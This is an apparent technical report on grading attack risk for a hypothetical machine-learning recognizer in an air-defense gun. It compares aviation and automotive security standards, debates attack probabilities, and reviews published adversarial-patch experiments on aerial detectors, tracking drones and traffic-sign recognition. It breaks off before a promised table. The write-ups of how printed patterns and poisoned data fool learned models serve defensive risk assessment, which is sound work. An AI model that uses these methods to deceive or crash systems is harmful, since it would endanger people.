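Civil aviation's security standards rate an attack by the severity of the failure it could cause. DO-326A, from the US standards body RTCA, sets out a process for protecting an aircraft from electronic attack, and DO-356A gives the methods. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes equivalent documents under different numbers. Aircraft safety engineers already sort failures by their effect into five classes: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. As Torens explains, DO-326A refers directly to these classes and has no security levels of its own. An analyst who finds a way into a flight computer works out which failure an intruder could cause and gives the attack the class of that failure.

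The class then affects how much protection the aircraft needs. DO-356A has four security assurance levels, from 0 to 3. Hazardous and catastrophic failures both require a defense at level 3, and catastrophic failures also require a second defense at level 2. The two defenses must be independent, different in kind and isolated from each other. A weapon program could copy this rule without changing its severity table, but so many weapon hazards are Catastrophic that the rule might apply to nearly every attack that matters.

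The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts both documents as a way to show compliance. *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) combines the severity of the safety effect with the difficulty of the attack. A shared severity scale doesn't determine how much risk is tolerable, since EASA notes that a risk with a "major" effect may be unacceptable for a large airplane but acceptable for a large helicopter.

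EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) replaced the European version of DO-326A, but Papageorgiou's *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (2026) still listed the older edition as the one EASA's guidance recognizes.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has imposed security conditions on individual aircraft designs since 2009. It proposed a general rule in *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). Under this rule, manufacturers would assess how severe each threat's effect would be and how likely someone is to exploit the weakness. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that the FAA had not sent a final version for approval by 1 June 2026.

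The FAA limits the proposal to "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", a term that includes malware but excludes physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming. For the invented gun, the term would cover a tampered parameter file but not a jammed radar in H5. It would also be hard to apply to a pattern painted on a drone, since the painter never gains access to the gun's electronics. A weapon program that borrowed the aviation method would need a broader definition of attack, or it would miss some of the easiest ways to fool a learned component.

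### How road-vehicle standards grade attacks

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, analysts give an attack several ratings, following steps that Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) describe in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*. The analyst picks an asset, such as the messages that control the brakes, and works out what damage would follow if someone altered, blocked or read them. The analyst then rates the damage to road users separately for safety, finance, operation and privacy, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety rating has to come from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, so security analysts share it with safety engineers. Analysts may add other categories if they can justify them.

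EVITA, an older European project, used the same four categories with scores from 0 to 4. Its example of an attacker sending cars false speed limits shows why separate ratings are useful. Abouelnaga and Jakobs report scores of 2 for safety, because distracted drivers might have light or moderate accidents; 2 for finance, because of speeding fines; 0 for privacy; and 4 for operation, because drivers would lose confidence in the system. When the attacker goes through the roadside equipment, the operational risk is higher than the safety risk. The military severity table would cover only the accidents and the financial loss.

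EVITA also gives extra weight to attacks that affect several vehicles. Fatal injuries score 3 if they involve one vehicle and 4 if they involve more. Jayaratne and colleagues object that ISO/SAE 21434, by contrast, considers only the individual vehicle. They propose simulating the traffic around an attacked car and reporting how many cases fall into each injury class. These counts have no upper limit, unlike a single grade. In their first scenario, a hacked car brakes suddenly and causes a pile-up, with two cases in the worst class, four in the next and one in the class below.

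The table below applies three of these schemes to the gun, treating aircraft as vehicles and the people affected as road users. The entries are inferences, since neither automotive scheme covers weapons.

| Outcome of the attack | MIL-STD-882E severity | ISO/SAE 21434 ratings | EVITA safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One helicopter shot down, 4 dead | Catastrophic | Safety severe | 3 |
| One airliner shot down, 150 dead | Catastrophic | Safety severe | 3 |
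| Twenty helicopters shot down, 80 dead | Catastrophic | Safety severe | 4 |
| Fifty guns out of action for two days, no injury or damage | Negligible or no mishap | Safety negligible, operation severe | 0 |
| Recognizer's parameters stolen and not used | No mishap | Needs an added category | 0 |

EVITA's extra severity level distinguishes harm to one helicopter from harm to twenty. But it counts vehicles rather than people, so the airliner scores lower than the twenty helicopters even though more people die. The privacy category doesn't cover the stolen parameters because in both schemes it concerns road users, not military secrets.

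### What a weapon program may change

Paragraph 4.3.3.d of MIL-STD-882E allows approved alternatives to the standard's tables if they are "derived from" the originals, but it doesn't define that term. A program that wants to borrow from the civil schemes therefore has to argue that its alternatives qualify.

Splitting the top category should be easy to justify. A program could use 1a for ten or more deaths or a loss of at least $100 million and 1b for the rest, and anyone could convert both back to category 1. The definition of a mishap also supports a rule that all losses from one attack count as one mishap. A category for stolen data would be harder to defend because nothing in the original table resembles it.

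There is a precedent for counting mission failure as a mishap. In *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019), the Space and Missile Systems Center, which then bought space systems for the Air Force, added the loss of mission capability to the definitions of mishap, safety and severity. A satellite failure can therefore be a mishap even if it injures no one. But the center's changes to the general requirements didn't alter the severity table, so they didn't specify how much lost capability makes a mishap Critical or Catastrophic. The center also kept the word "unplanned" in its definition of a space mishap, which leaves the argument about enemy action unresolved.

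The main objection to such changes is that they make programs harder to compare. One stated purpose of MIL-STD-882E is to make hazard management more consistent across programs, and officials who oversee several weapons need "Serious" to mean the same thing in each. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test organization, shows both the benefit and the drawback. In *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), it requires engineers to assess personnel, equipment, downtime and the environment separately, because a safeguard that protects one may not protect another. This is close to the automotive approach, and it makes downtime visible.

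The Arnold Engineering Development Complex also uses its own risk matrix. A risk that is Serious under MIL-STD-882E is Medium there, and the standard's Medium and Low are both Low. For software, however, the complex rates the standard's Serious as High. The complex publishes these conversions, so readers can translate most of the results, but they can't tell from a "Low" alone whether the original rating was Medium or Low.

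Using a civil standard's risk levels unchanged would be worse, since LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, found no direct alignment between the two standards' levels. The software vendor itemis warns that such mismatches tend to go unnoticed in automotive work because each analysis looks consistent by itself. It recommends choosing the categories once for the whole organization.

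A simpler option is to keep the standard grade and add fields to the hazard tracking system for the largest plausible number of deaths, the number of guns that share the weakness and the effect on the mission. This shouldn't need approval under 4.3.3.d, and H1 would remain comparable with hazards in other weapons. But the extra fields don't change the risk level, which determines who has to accept the risk. An official in a hurry could accept the backdoor that downs 20 helicopters on the same terms as a fault that downs one. For weapons that share a learned component across a fleet, it therefore seems worth seeking approval for a split top category, preferably one that a whole service adopts.

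## Putting a probability on a deliberate attack

Probability is much harder to estimate than severity for a deliberate attack. The Department of Defense defines probability as "an expression of the likelihood of occurrence of a mishap", which Koopman and Widen quote unchanged from Change 1. The safety engineer estimates how many mishaps to expect in the life of one item. This works for causes like low sun, which occur at about the same rate however well the gun copes with them. But an enemy chooses when to attack, looks for the conditions in which the gun performs worst, and may switch methods when the designers fix a weakness.

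### The accidental route to H1

With invented inputs, the calculation for H1 without an attacker runs as follows:

- One gun encounters friendly or crewed aircraft 2,000 times in its service life.
- The recognizer labels 1 in 1,000 of them hostile.
- The operator wrongly approves firing in 1 in 100 of those cases.
- One in four of these firings kills someone aboard.

2,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.005

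The program should therefore expect five fatal mishaps for every 1,000 gun lifetimes. That rate falls within Occasional (C), which makes the risk level High for a Catastrophic hazard.

Engineers could check most of these inputs, since units can count encounters and testers can count wrong labels. But the error rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average, which can hide a serious weakness. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) describes a system that identifies aircraft parts and sees far more parts from airplanes than from helicopters. It could misidentify every helicopter part and still score well overall.

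The gun's recognizer might mislabel one rare type of helicopter nearly every time. This would cause few accidents, because that type seldom flies past. But an attacker who learned of the weakness could exploit it deliberately, so the program can't reuse the average error rate to estimate the probability that an attack succeeds.

### The attack route to H1

Suppose an enemy agent sticks a pattern on a friendly helicopter that will soon fly past the gun. The pattern makes the recognizer misidentify the helicopter in 40% of attempts. The operator then wrongly approves firing in 20% of those cases, far more often than before, because the agent has chosen a day when real drones are attacking and the operator is in a hurry. As before, a quarter of the firings kill someone.

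0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.02

This is the expected number of fatal mishaps per attempt. The probability table requires a figure for the gun's whole life, so the engineer has to multiply by the expected number of attempts over that lifetime. The table below does this for four attempt rates and shows what each would mean for a fleet of 200 guns.

| Expected attempts per gun lifetime | Expected attempts across 200 guns | Expected fatal mishaps per gun lifetime | Probability level | Risk level |
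|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.0002 | Remote (D) | Serious |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.001 | Occasional (C) | High |
| 1 | 200 | 0.02 | Probable (B) | High |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.4 | Frequent (A) | High |

The gun, pattern and operator are the same in every row, so the attempt rate alone moves the hazard from Remote to Frequent. It is also the only input that testing the gun cannot supply. To bring the attack route down to Medium, the program would have to expect fewer than 0.00005 attempts per gun lifetime. For 200 guns, that means about a 1% chance that anyone ever tries the attack on any of them.

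At first the attack may make no difference to H1's risk level, because the accidental route already makes it High. But if better training data makes accidental mislabeling a hundred times rarer, the accidental route contributes only 0.00005, which is Remote. The risk level then depends on whether the attempt rate, which the engineers don't know, is above or below roughly 0.05.

All these figures are expected counts, which only approximate probabilities, although the Department of Defense labels its example levels "probability of occurrence". The difference is trivial when the expected count is small. With 20 attempts, however, the expected count is 0.4, and the chance of at least one fatal mishap is about 0.33 if the attempts are independent.

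The attempts may not be independent. The 40% could instead be the chance that the pattern works at all, in which case it will deceive the recognizer either every time or never. The expected count is still 0.4, but the chance of at least one mishap falls to about 0.26, and any mishaps are more likely to cluster. The level is Frequent under either assumption. With 100 attempts, the expected count would be 2, which is too large to be a probability.

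### The dispute over attack probabilities

Analysts of terrorism risk have argued about the same missing number for years. A common formula in US homeland security multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attempted attack succeeds) and consequence (the resulting loss). For H1, the attempt rate corresponds to threat and the 0.02 to vulnerability, while the severity category stands in for consequence.

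The risk analyst Tony Cox criticized this formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). He argued that it ignores correlations between its three parts, that analysts cannot simply add up the resulting risks, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. He also argued that the scores do not show how best to spend a defensive budget.

The gun illustrates the problem of correlation. Suppose the pattern works only in clear air, and the air is clear on half of all days. An attempt then has a 0.04 chance of causing a fatal mishap on clear days, and an average chance of 0.02 over all days. An enemy who can see the weather will attack only on clear days, so multiplying the averages gives half the true risk. Adding risks can also give the wrong total. If the enemy has one team of agents and will attempt either the pattern or the poisoned data, a program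 that adds the full risk of both counts the same team twice.

Cox's deeper objection is that attackers adapt to defenses. He recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then chooses a defense on that basis.

Suppose the enemy can make one attempt, and the chance of a fatal mishap is 0.02 with the pattern and 0.01 with poisoned data. The program has the resources to make either the pattern ten times less effective or both attacks three times less effective. Protecting against both is the better choice, because it leaves a risk of about 0.007. If the program protected only against the pattern, the enemy would switch to poisoned data, and the risk would be 0.01. A program that assumed the enemy would use the pattern regardless would underestimate that risk as 0.002 and concentrate on the pattern.

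Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended attack probabilities against similar objections from a National Research Council committee. They pointed out that officials already make decisions on uncertain intelligence, and that vague words can hide disagreement. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65-35 in favor, but State Department readers had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80-20 in favor to 80-20 against. The standard's verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible", could easily hide the same kind of disagreement.

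Ezell and colleagues conceded that absolute probabilities are very hard to get from experts, who can more easily compare one attack with another. They suggested estimating probabilities for the current defenses and reassessing them whenever the defenses change. They would show officials the old estimate alongside the new one, because the enemy may not notice a new defense. Their position also has practical support, because a program with a limited budget has to deal with some attacks before others and so must rank them, even if nobody writes down a number.

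Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that a ranking of attacks by likelihood can become wrong if the enemy learns of it. Suppose experts rank five attacks and the enemy sees the list. The enemy avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they may not work, and carries out the third. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. This example is a little artificial for a weapon, since an enemy would first have to obtain the program's hazard records.

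Another of their examples doesn't involve a leak. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Without a defense, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for each of them. If the attacker knows only the odds, he chooses B, and defending heavily against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for protecting partly against both. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, he switches to A whenever it won't. Partial protection against both then saves an expected 576,000 lives, while defending only against B still saves 540,000. The best defense therefore changes even though the defender's estimates of each plan's chance of success stay the same.

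In their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) added that analysts can't allow for what attackers know if the attackers know more than the analysts. They also rejected the complaint that they had used toy examples, because one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. This is logically correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula would mislead a real weapon program.

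Brown and Cox recommend listing every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defense whose worst expected loss across those sets is smallest. This method ranks defenses, so much of the disagreement is about whether to rank attacks or defenses. MIL-STD-882E requires a grade for each hazard, which is closer to ranking attacks, so a program that follows it still has to fill in the probability column.

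### Four ways to fill the cell

For the pattern attack on H1, a program could do any of the following.

| Method | Entry for the pattern attack | What the entry lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the attempt rate | 0.05 attempts × 0.02 = 0.001: Occasional, High | Evidence for the 0.05 |
| Assume an attempt and score success | 0.02, which would read as Probable, High | Whether anyone will try |
| Rate the attack's feasibility | A rating from very low to high | A frequency, and the enemy's motive |
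| Keep a separate security score | None in the matrix; the score appears beside it | A combined risk level |

#### Estimating the attempt rate

Of the four methods, only this one keeps the ordinary meaning of the risk matrix. Accidental and hostile mishaps have the same unit, so the engineer can add 0.005 and 0.001 and grade H1 on the total of 0.006. *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis* (Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy, 2007) set a precedent by using one general formula for natural and human-caused hazards.

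Estimating the probability that someone attempts an attack also lets analysts account for a defense's deterrent effect. Ezell and colleagues cite an assessment that protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly discourage terrorists from trying to use them. Deterrence does not apply to hazards such as mud, which lands on a gun's lens whether or not the gun has a wiper.

The attempt rate is hard to estimate because it is a forecast about war. A rate of 0.05 might mean that one gun in 20 will be sent to a war where an enemy tries the pattern once. Neither the safety engineer nor the security tester is in a good position to judge that.

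Past records won't help much either. In their rejoinder, Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a conflict-forecasting system funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Simple models that relied mainly on the recent past came close to the 80% accuracy target but missed every outbreak and end of conflict. An engineer who expects no attempted attacks because none are on record would be forecasting the same way.

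#### Assuming an attempt

The program could instead assume that the enemy makes the attempt and grade only the probability of what follows, which is 0.02 for H1. Testers can estimate much of this figure by trying the pattern on the recognizer and running operators through simulated engagements, and the result doesn't depend on intelligence about the enemy's plans.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes a similar measure that civil safety engineers use for protective equipment, the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety device fails when it is needed. An attack could count as a demand, but ordinary demands aren't chosen to exploit the conditions in which the device is weakest. Kroll and Berzins similarly point out that when a guarantee holds only under stated assumptions, an adversary may deliberately create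 conditions that violate them.

The chance that an attack succeeds can also depend on the attacker's patience. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success exceeds some threshold. A more patient attacker waits longer but succeeds more often per attempt, so this chance has no single value until someone specifies how the attacker decides when to act. Testers should therefore state the conditions they assumed, and probably include the ones that suit the attacker best.

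The larger problem is that putting a conditional score into the ordinary risk matrix changes what the matrix's levels mean. "Probable" normally means at least one mishap per 100 gun lifetimes, but for the pattern it would mean at least one per 100 attempts. These are equivalent only if each gun faces exactly one attempt, so scoring this way still involves an unstated guess that the attempt rate is one per gun lifetime.

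Scoring attacks by conditional probability, the chance of a fatal mishap given an attempt, can reverse the order of two hazards. Suppose the enemy is likely to try the pattern 20 times per gun lifetime, with a 0.02 chance of a fatal mishap each time. A second attack requires a spy inside the recognizer's supplier. It has a 0.5 chance of a fatal mishap per attempt, but the program expects only 0.0001 attempts per gun lifetime. Scored by expected fatal mishaps per gun lifetime, the pattern is Frequent at 0.4 and the spy attack is Remote at 0.00005. Conditional scoring instead rates the spy attack Frequent and the pattern only Probable.

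Conditional scores would also put most attacks that could kill someone at the High risk level. For a Catastrophic hazard, the level drops to Serious only if fewer than one attempt in 1,000 causes a mishap. To show this with 95% confidence by direct trials, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a mishap. Showing that the risk is Medium would take about three million. If nearly every attack is rated High, the matrix no longer helps a program decide which to fix first.

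It is still more reasonable to assume an attempted attack on a weapon than on a car, because the army buys the gun to fight an enemy who has good reason to interfere with it. The assumption may also be prudent when the enemy's intentions could change faster than the army can modify the gun. But a score conditional on an attempt isn't a probability as MIL-STD-882E defines it. A program that wants to use such a score in the risk matrix should seek approval for a tailored definition and mark every grade that relies on it.

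#### Rating feasibility

The final draft of ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), expresses risk in terms of attack feasibility and impact, so analysts of road vehicles don't need to estimate how often attacks will happen. It defines attack feasibility as "the ease of successfully carrying out the corresponding set of actions". Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain that feasibility is high if an attack takes little effort and very low if it takes a very large effort.

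The standard doesn't prescribe a way to measure effort, but it gives three examples. One rates attacks only by the attacker's route, with network attacks rated high and attacks that need physical access rated very low. Another uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used method of scoring software flaws. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) shows that this method also rates every physical attack very low, because even the easiest one scores 0.91, below the cutoff of 1.05. A weapon program should be wary of both methods, since an enemy may gain physical access by capturing a gun or bribing a mechanic.

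The third method adds points for five kinds of effort. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Here are invented scores for the pattern attack, for the attacker who first develops it and for a copycat who finds the pattern published.

| Factor | Range of points | First attacker | Copycat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 to 19 | 17 (up to six months) | 1 (up to a week) |
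| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 to 11 | 7 (confidential) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 to 10 | 10 (difficult) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 to 9 | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| Total and feasibility | | 40, very low | 14, medium |

If the helicopter were parked where the copycat could reach it easily, the window of opportunity would score 1 instead of 10. The total would fall to 5, and feasibility would be high.

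Real examples vary just as widely. Breier and Hou rated an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt the check on a software update. The same technique might let an intruder load tampered parameters into the gun. They rated feasibility very low for the first attacker. For someone repeating a known attack, they rated it high with unlimited access to the hardware, medium with a workshop's access, and low for a thief with little time. They propose giving a design no credit for resisting such attacks without supporting evidence. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) reports a similar jump for an attack on a car's lane-keeping. Once the attacker no longer needed knowledge of the system, the total fell by 13 points to 8, and feasibility rose by two grades to high.

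These swings are partly a strength, because an attack does become more dangerous when someone publishes instructions for it. A feasibility rating also makes the analyst write down the reason for the change, and it doesn't require a forecast of war. But Breier and Hou cite complaints from industry that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently, and a study of machine-learning models for automated driving which concluded that a single value can't express the attacker's effort.

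A feasibility rating also doesn't measure motive, and it doesn't correspond naturally to a probability level in the risk matrix. "High feasibility" doesn't mean Frequent, because an attack can be easy but not worth carrying out. If a program converts the four ratings into four probability levels, it is inventing frequencies without data, and it can't add them to the 0.005 from accidents.

#### Keeping a separate score

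The last method uses the matrix only for accidents and scores attacks separately. For example, *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing attacks on machine learning, scores each attack by combining its feasibility, based on a questionnaire about the system, with its impact and success rate. A security tester could use this score to compare the pattern with poisoned data in more detail than a single probability level allows.

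Accident grades keep their ordinary meaning, and nobody has to guess how often someone will attempt an attack. But the official who accepts the risk sees two results and has no rule for combining them. If better training data and a second sensor cut the probability of H1's accidental route to Improbable, the matrix would show Medium, even though the pattern still worked as well as before. The official might reasonably take Medium as the risk of the whole hazard.

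A program can reduce this danger by recording the conditional figure next to the accident grade, along with the attempt rate at which the risk level would change. For H1, the note might read, "0.02 fatal mishaps per attempt; High if at least one gun in 20 faces an attempt." Intelligence staff then only have to judge whether the rate is likely to be above or below that threshold, which is easier than estimating it from scratch. They may still be wrong, especially if the enemy knows something they don't, but the official can see which assumption the grade depends on. The threshold is also accurate only if the 0.02 is, so testers would need to measure how often the pattern deceives the recognizer and how often operators catch the error.

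## What experiments show about the path from a fooled model to physical harm

The figure of 0.02 fatal mishaps per attempt is based on invented rates. Researchers have published many tests of whether a pattern fools a model, but far fewer of what happens afterward.

Published tests measure three things. Researchers may paste a pattern into a stored image and check whether the model errs. They may print the pattern, put it on a real object and film it as the distance, angle and light change. Or they may run the whole system, including its tracking software and motors, and see whether it does something harmful. Only harmful behavior by the whole system is evidence of a mishap. For H1, that evidence would require a trial in which the real gun, with its firing circuit disconnected, turned toward a marked helicopter and the operator approved firing.

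### Patches seen from the air

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), researchers at the Dutch organization TNO tried to hide large military assets from software that searches drone footage. A patch covering a small part of an asset could stop the software from finding it. TNO called such patches a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. But Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, pointed out that the TNO team had not printed its patches and photographed them from the air.

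Du and colleagues used real cars to test an attack on a car detector. The detector was based on YOLOv3, a widely used model from 2018, and they assumed the attacker knew everything about it. They placed printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on car roofs, or long strips on the ground around the cars. They filmed three cars from a building at a height of 40 meters and from a drone at 60 meters. With a patch on the roof, the detector's average confidence that a car was present fell to between 20% and 75% of its level for the same car without a patch.

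A patch can lower the system's confidence without making it miss the car. The usual cutoff for reporting an object is 0.5, so a car that scored 0.9 without a patch would still be reported at 75% of that score, or about 0.67. The researchers analyzed 5,783 frames with patches, but these amount to less than four minutes of video, and neighboring frames show nearly the same scene. The evidence is therefore closer to 11 trials, one for each combination of place, car, patch, light and motion in their results.

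Tests on stored images also ranked the strips and the roof sheet in the wrong order. On images of the street, the strips cut confidence by 81% and the roof sheet by 71%, but on the real street the roof sheet worked better. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) suggests that the strips work only if they stay in the right position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. The paper takes its figures for printed patches from Du and colleagues, so it doesn't add a second field test.

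Woo and Lee do provide a useful comparison with random patterns on stored images. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there.

| Images | No patch | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof patch, original images | 56 | 20 | 6 |
| Roof patch, simulated weather | 34 | 16 | 7 |
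| Strips around the car, original images | 56 | 27 | 7 |
| Strips around the car, simulated weather | 34 | 18 | 10 |

A random pattern on the roof lowers the score from 56 to 20, presumably because it hides much of the car. Simulated weather lowers it to 34 with no pattern. A safety engineer would recognize both as accidental causes, since a tarpaulin or fog could have a similar effect. Only the further drop from 20 to 6 comes from the attacker's design of the pattern. Without a random pattern for comparison, a tester would attribute the whole drop from 56 to 6 to that design.

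In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) used the same street images to test a defense. They trained a detector on images with blacked-out backgrounds and random patches on the cars, so that it would rely on features of the car itself. The table shows average confidence that a car is present.

| Detector | No patch | Pasted patch, attacker unaware of the defense | Pasted patch, attacker aware of the defense | Printed patch, attacker unaware of the defense |
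|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Retrained on local images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Retrained with the ARMOR defense | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The defense clearly helped, but how much depends on the attacker. Of five attack variations that took the defense into account, the most effective reduced confidence to 0.48, just below the usual cutoff. The results for printed patches come from an attacker who didn't know about the defense. In video with motion blur, the defended detector's confidence for cars without a patch was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary retraining. If the gun's recognizer behaved the same way, defending it against patches could make accidental errors more common.

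Some patches may also be easy to detect themselves. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) describes 24 patches, most of which made vehicles much harder to detect. But a second model trained to look for patches usually found them more easily than the vehicle detector found vehicles. The exceptions were two black-and-white patches, which differed greatly from the patches in the second model's training data.

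All these aerial tests tried to make a detector miss an object, which corresponds to H2. For H1 to occur, the recognizer has to detect a helicopter and give it a particular wrong label. The cameras in these tests also pointed down at cars, whereas the gun's camera points up at aircraft.

### From a wrong outline to a crash

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) followed an attack on small drones through to its physical effect. These drones follow a chosen person at a steady distance, a function that some US police departments use. Such a drone typically judges distance by how large the person looks in the image. The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern, which makes the tracking software draw too small an outline. The drone reacts as if the person were moving away and flies closer.

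The researchers built a drone and gave the attacker full knowledge of its tracking model. In these tests, the attack had a 100% success rate in drawing the drone close enough for someone to capture it, interfere with its sensors or make it crash. The researchers also demonstrated the attack on three commercial drones whose software they couldn't inspect, and these demonstrations ended in capture or a crash. They show that the attack can work on a commercial drone, but not how often it would.

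A test on stored images would have missed an important part of this attack, because stored images don't change in response to the model's errors. Each error moves the drone, which changes the next image and can lead to another error. One error could also lead to another with the gun, if the operator saw it turn toward a helicopter and took the movement as confirmation that the target was hostile. This is speculation, but a trial of the whole system could check it.

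### Stop signs and braking distance

Research on autonomous driving shows most clearly how an attack can fool a model but fail against the system around it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested five combinations of published attacks and detectors. Each attack used a pattern meant to hide a stop sign from a detector that the attack's designers had studied.

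The researchers printed the signs, filmed them from 45 meters down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then put these detection rates into a driving simulator with tracking, planning and braking software. They ran the simulated car ten times for each combination at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles per hour. They also ran it with unaltered signs, and drew conclusions only from speeds at which the car always stopped for those signs.

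The attacks hid the stop sign in 5% to 71% of cases, averaged over all distances, but none made the car run it.

The average success rates were misleading because the attacks worked best far from the sign, where the car didn't yet need to brake. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 meters to stop. Between 15 and 20 meters from the sign, one detector still found it in 90% of frames under an attack with an average success rate of 53%. Tracking software also fills in gaps between detections. With settings from Baidu's Apollo driving system, it starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If the detector misses 10% of frames independently, the chance that it misses all six frames in a given run is one in a million.

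The researchers then redesigned three of the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking. Average success against the detectors rose fairly modestly, from 55% to 74%, but the simulated car now ran the stop sign in about 70% of trials on average.

The original result of zero also depended on how hard the car braked. In a further test at 35 miles per hour, one of the original attacks caused violations in up to half of the runs when the car braked gently, but in none when it braked hard. Patterns on pedestrians' shirts were more dangerous, leading to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs even before any redesign. The first stop-sign result therefore doesn't show that attacks on models are generally harmless.

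### Commercial cars that remember signs

Simulated cars may differ from real ones, and manufacturers don't publish their software. An early study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign recognition on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) checked how widely such attacks work.

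Researchers tested four car models from popular brands by driving them at 5 miles per hour toward altered stop signs and speed limit signs on a sunny rooftop parking lot. The attacker had no access to the cars' software and designed the patterns for the signs on publicly available machine learning models, hoping the patterns would also work on the cars. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

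The cars identified unaltered signs correctly every time. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack failed in all three runs for 28 and succeeded in all three for two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on models the attacker hadn't seen. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. The tests recorded only what the car displayed, not how the car or its driver responded, so they don't show whether either successful attack would have led to harm.

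The researchers found one possible reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even if the sign then disappeared for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 0.9 chance of success at each, it will hide the sign only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A fake sign has to be detected only once, so even with an independent 0.1 chance at each of the ten moments, it would succeed 65% of the time.

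Memory can't explain every failed attack, because the car that didn't remember stop signs resisted all the attacks and the only car they fooled did remember them. Differences between the public models and the cars' own models probably matter too.

For the gun, the effect of memory depends on which label persists. If a track keeps a "hostile" label after receiving it once, a single misclassification could be enough to cause H1. If it keeps a "friendly" label instead, H1 becomes less likely, but an enemy drone has to be misclassified as friendly only once to cause H2.

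### From errors in frames to a hazard

Safety engineers need a way to convert errors in single frames into the probability of a hazard. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example at NASA's Ames Research Center. A model checks images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft for no-entry signs, and software alerts the pilots if the model detects a sign in at least 6 of 12 images. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign at most 2 times in 10,000 taxi operations.

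The alert fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images. If it misses the sign in each image independently with probability *p*, the probability of failure is the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. With *p* = 0.1, this is about 0.00005, which is within the limit. The highest acceptable *p* is about 0.124. If an attack raised *p* from 0.1 to 0.5, the probability of failure would be 0.39, nearly 8,000 times as high.

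We can apply the same calculation to the gun, using invented rates. Suppose the recognizer labels a friendly helicopter hostile in 5% of frames without an attack and 60% with one, and labels an enemy drone hostile in 90% of frames. The table shows the results if the gun needs different numbers of "hostile" labels in 12 frames.

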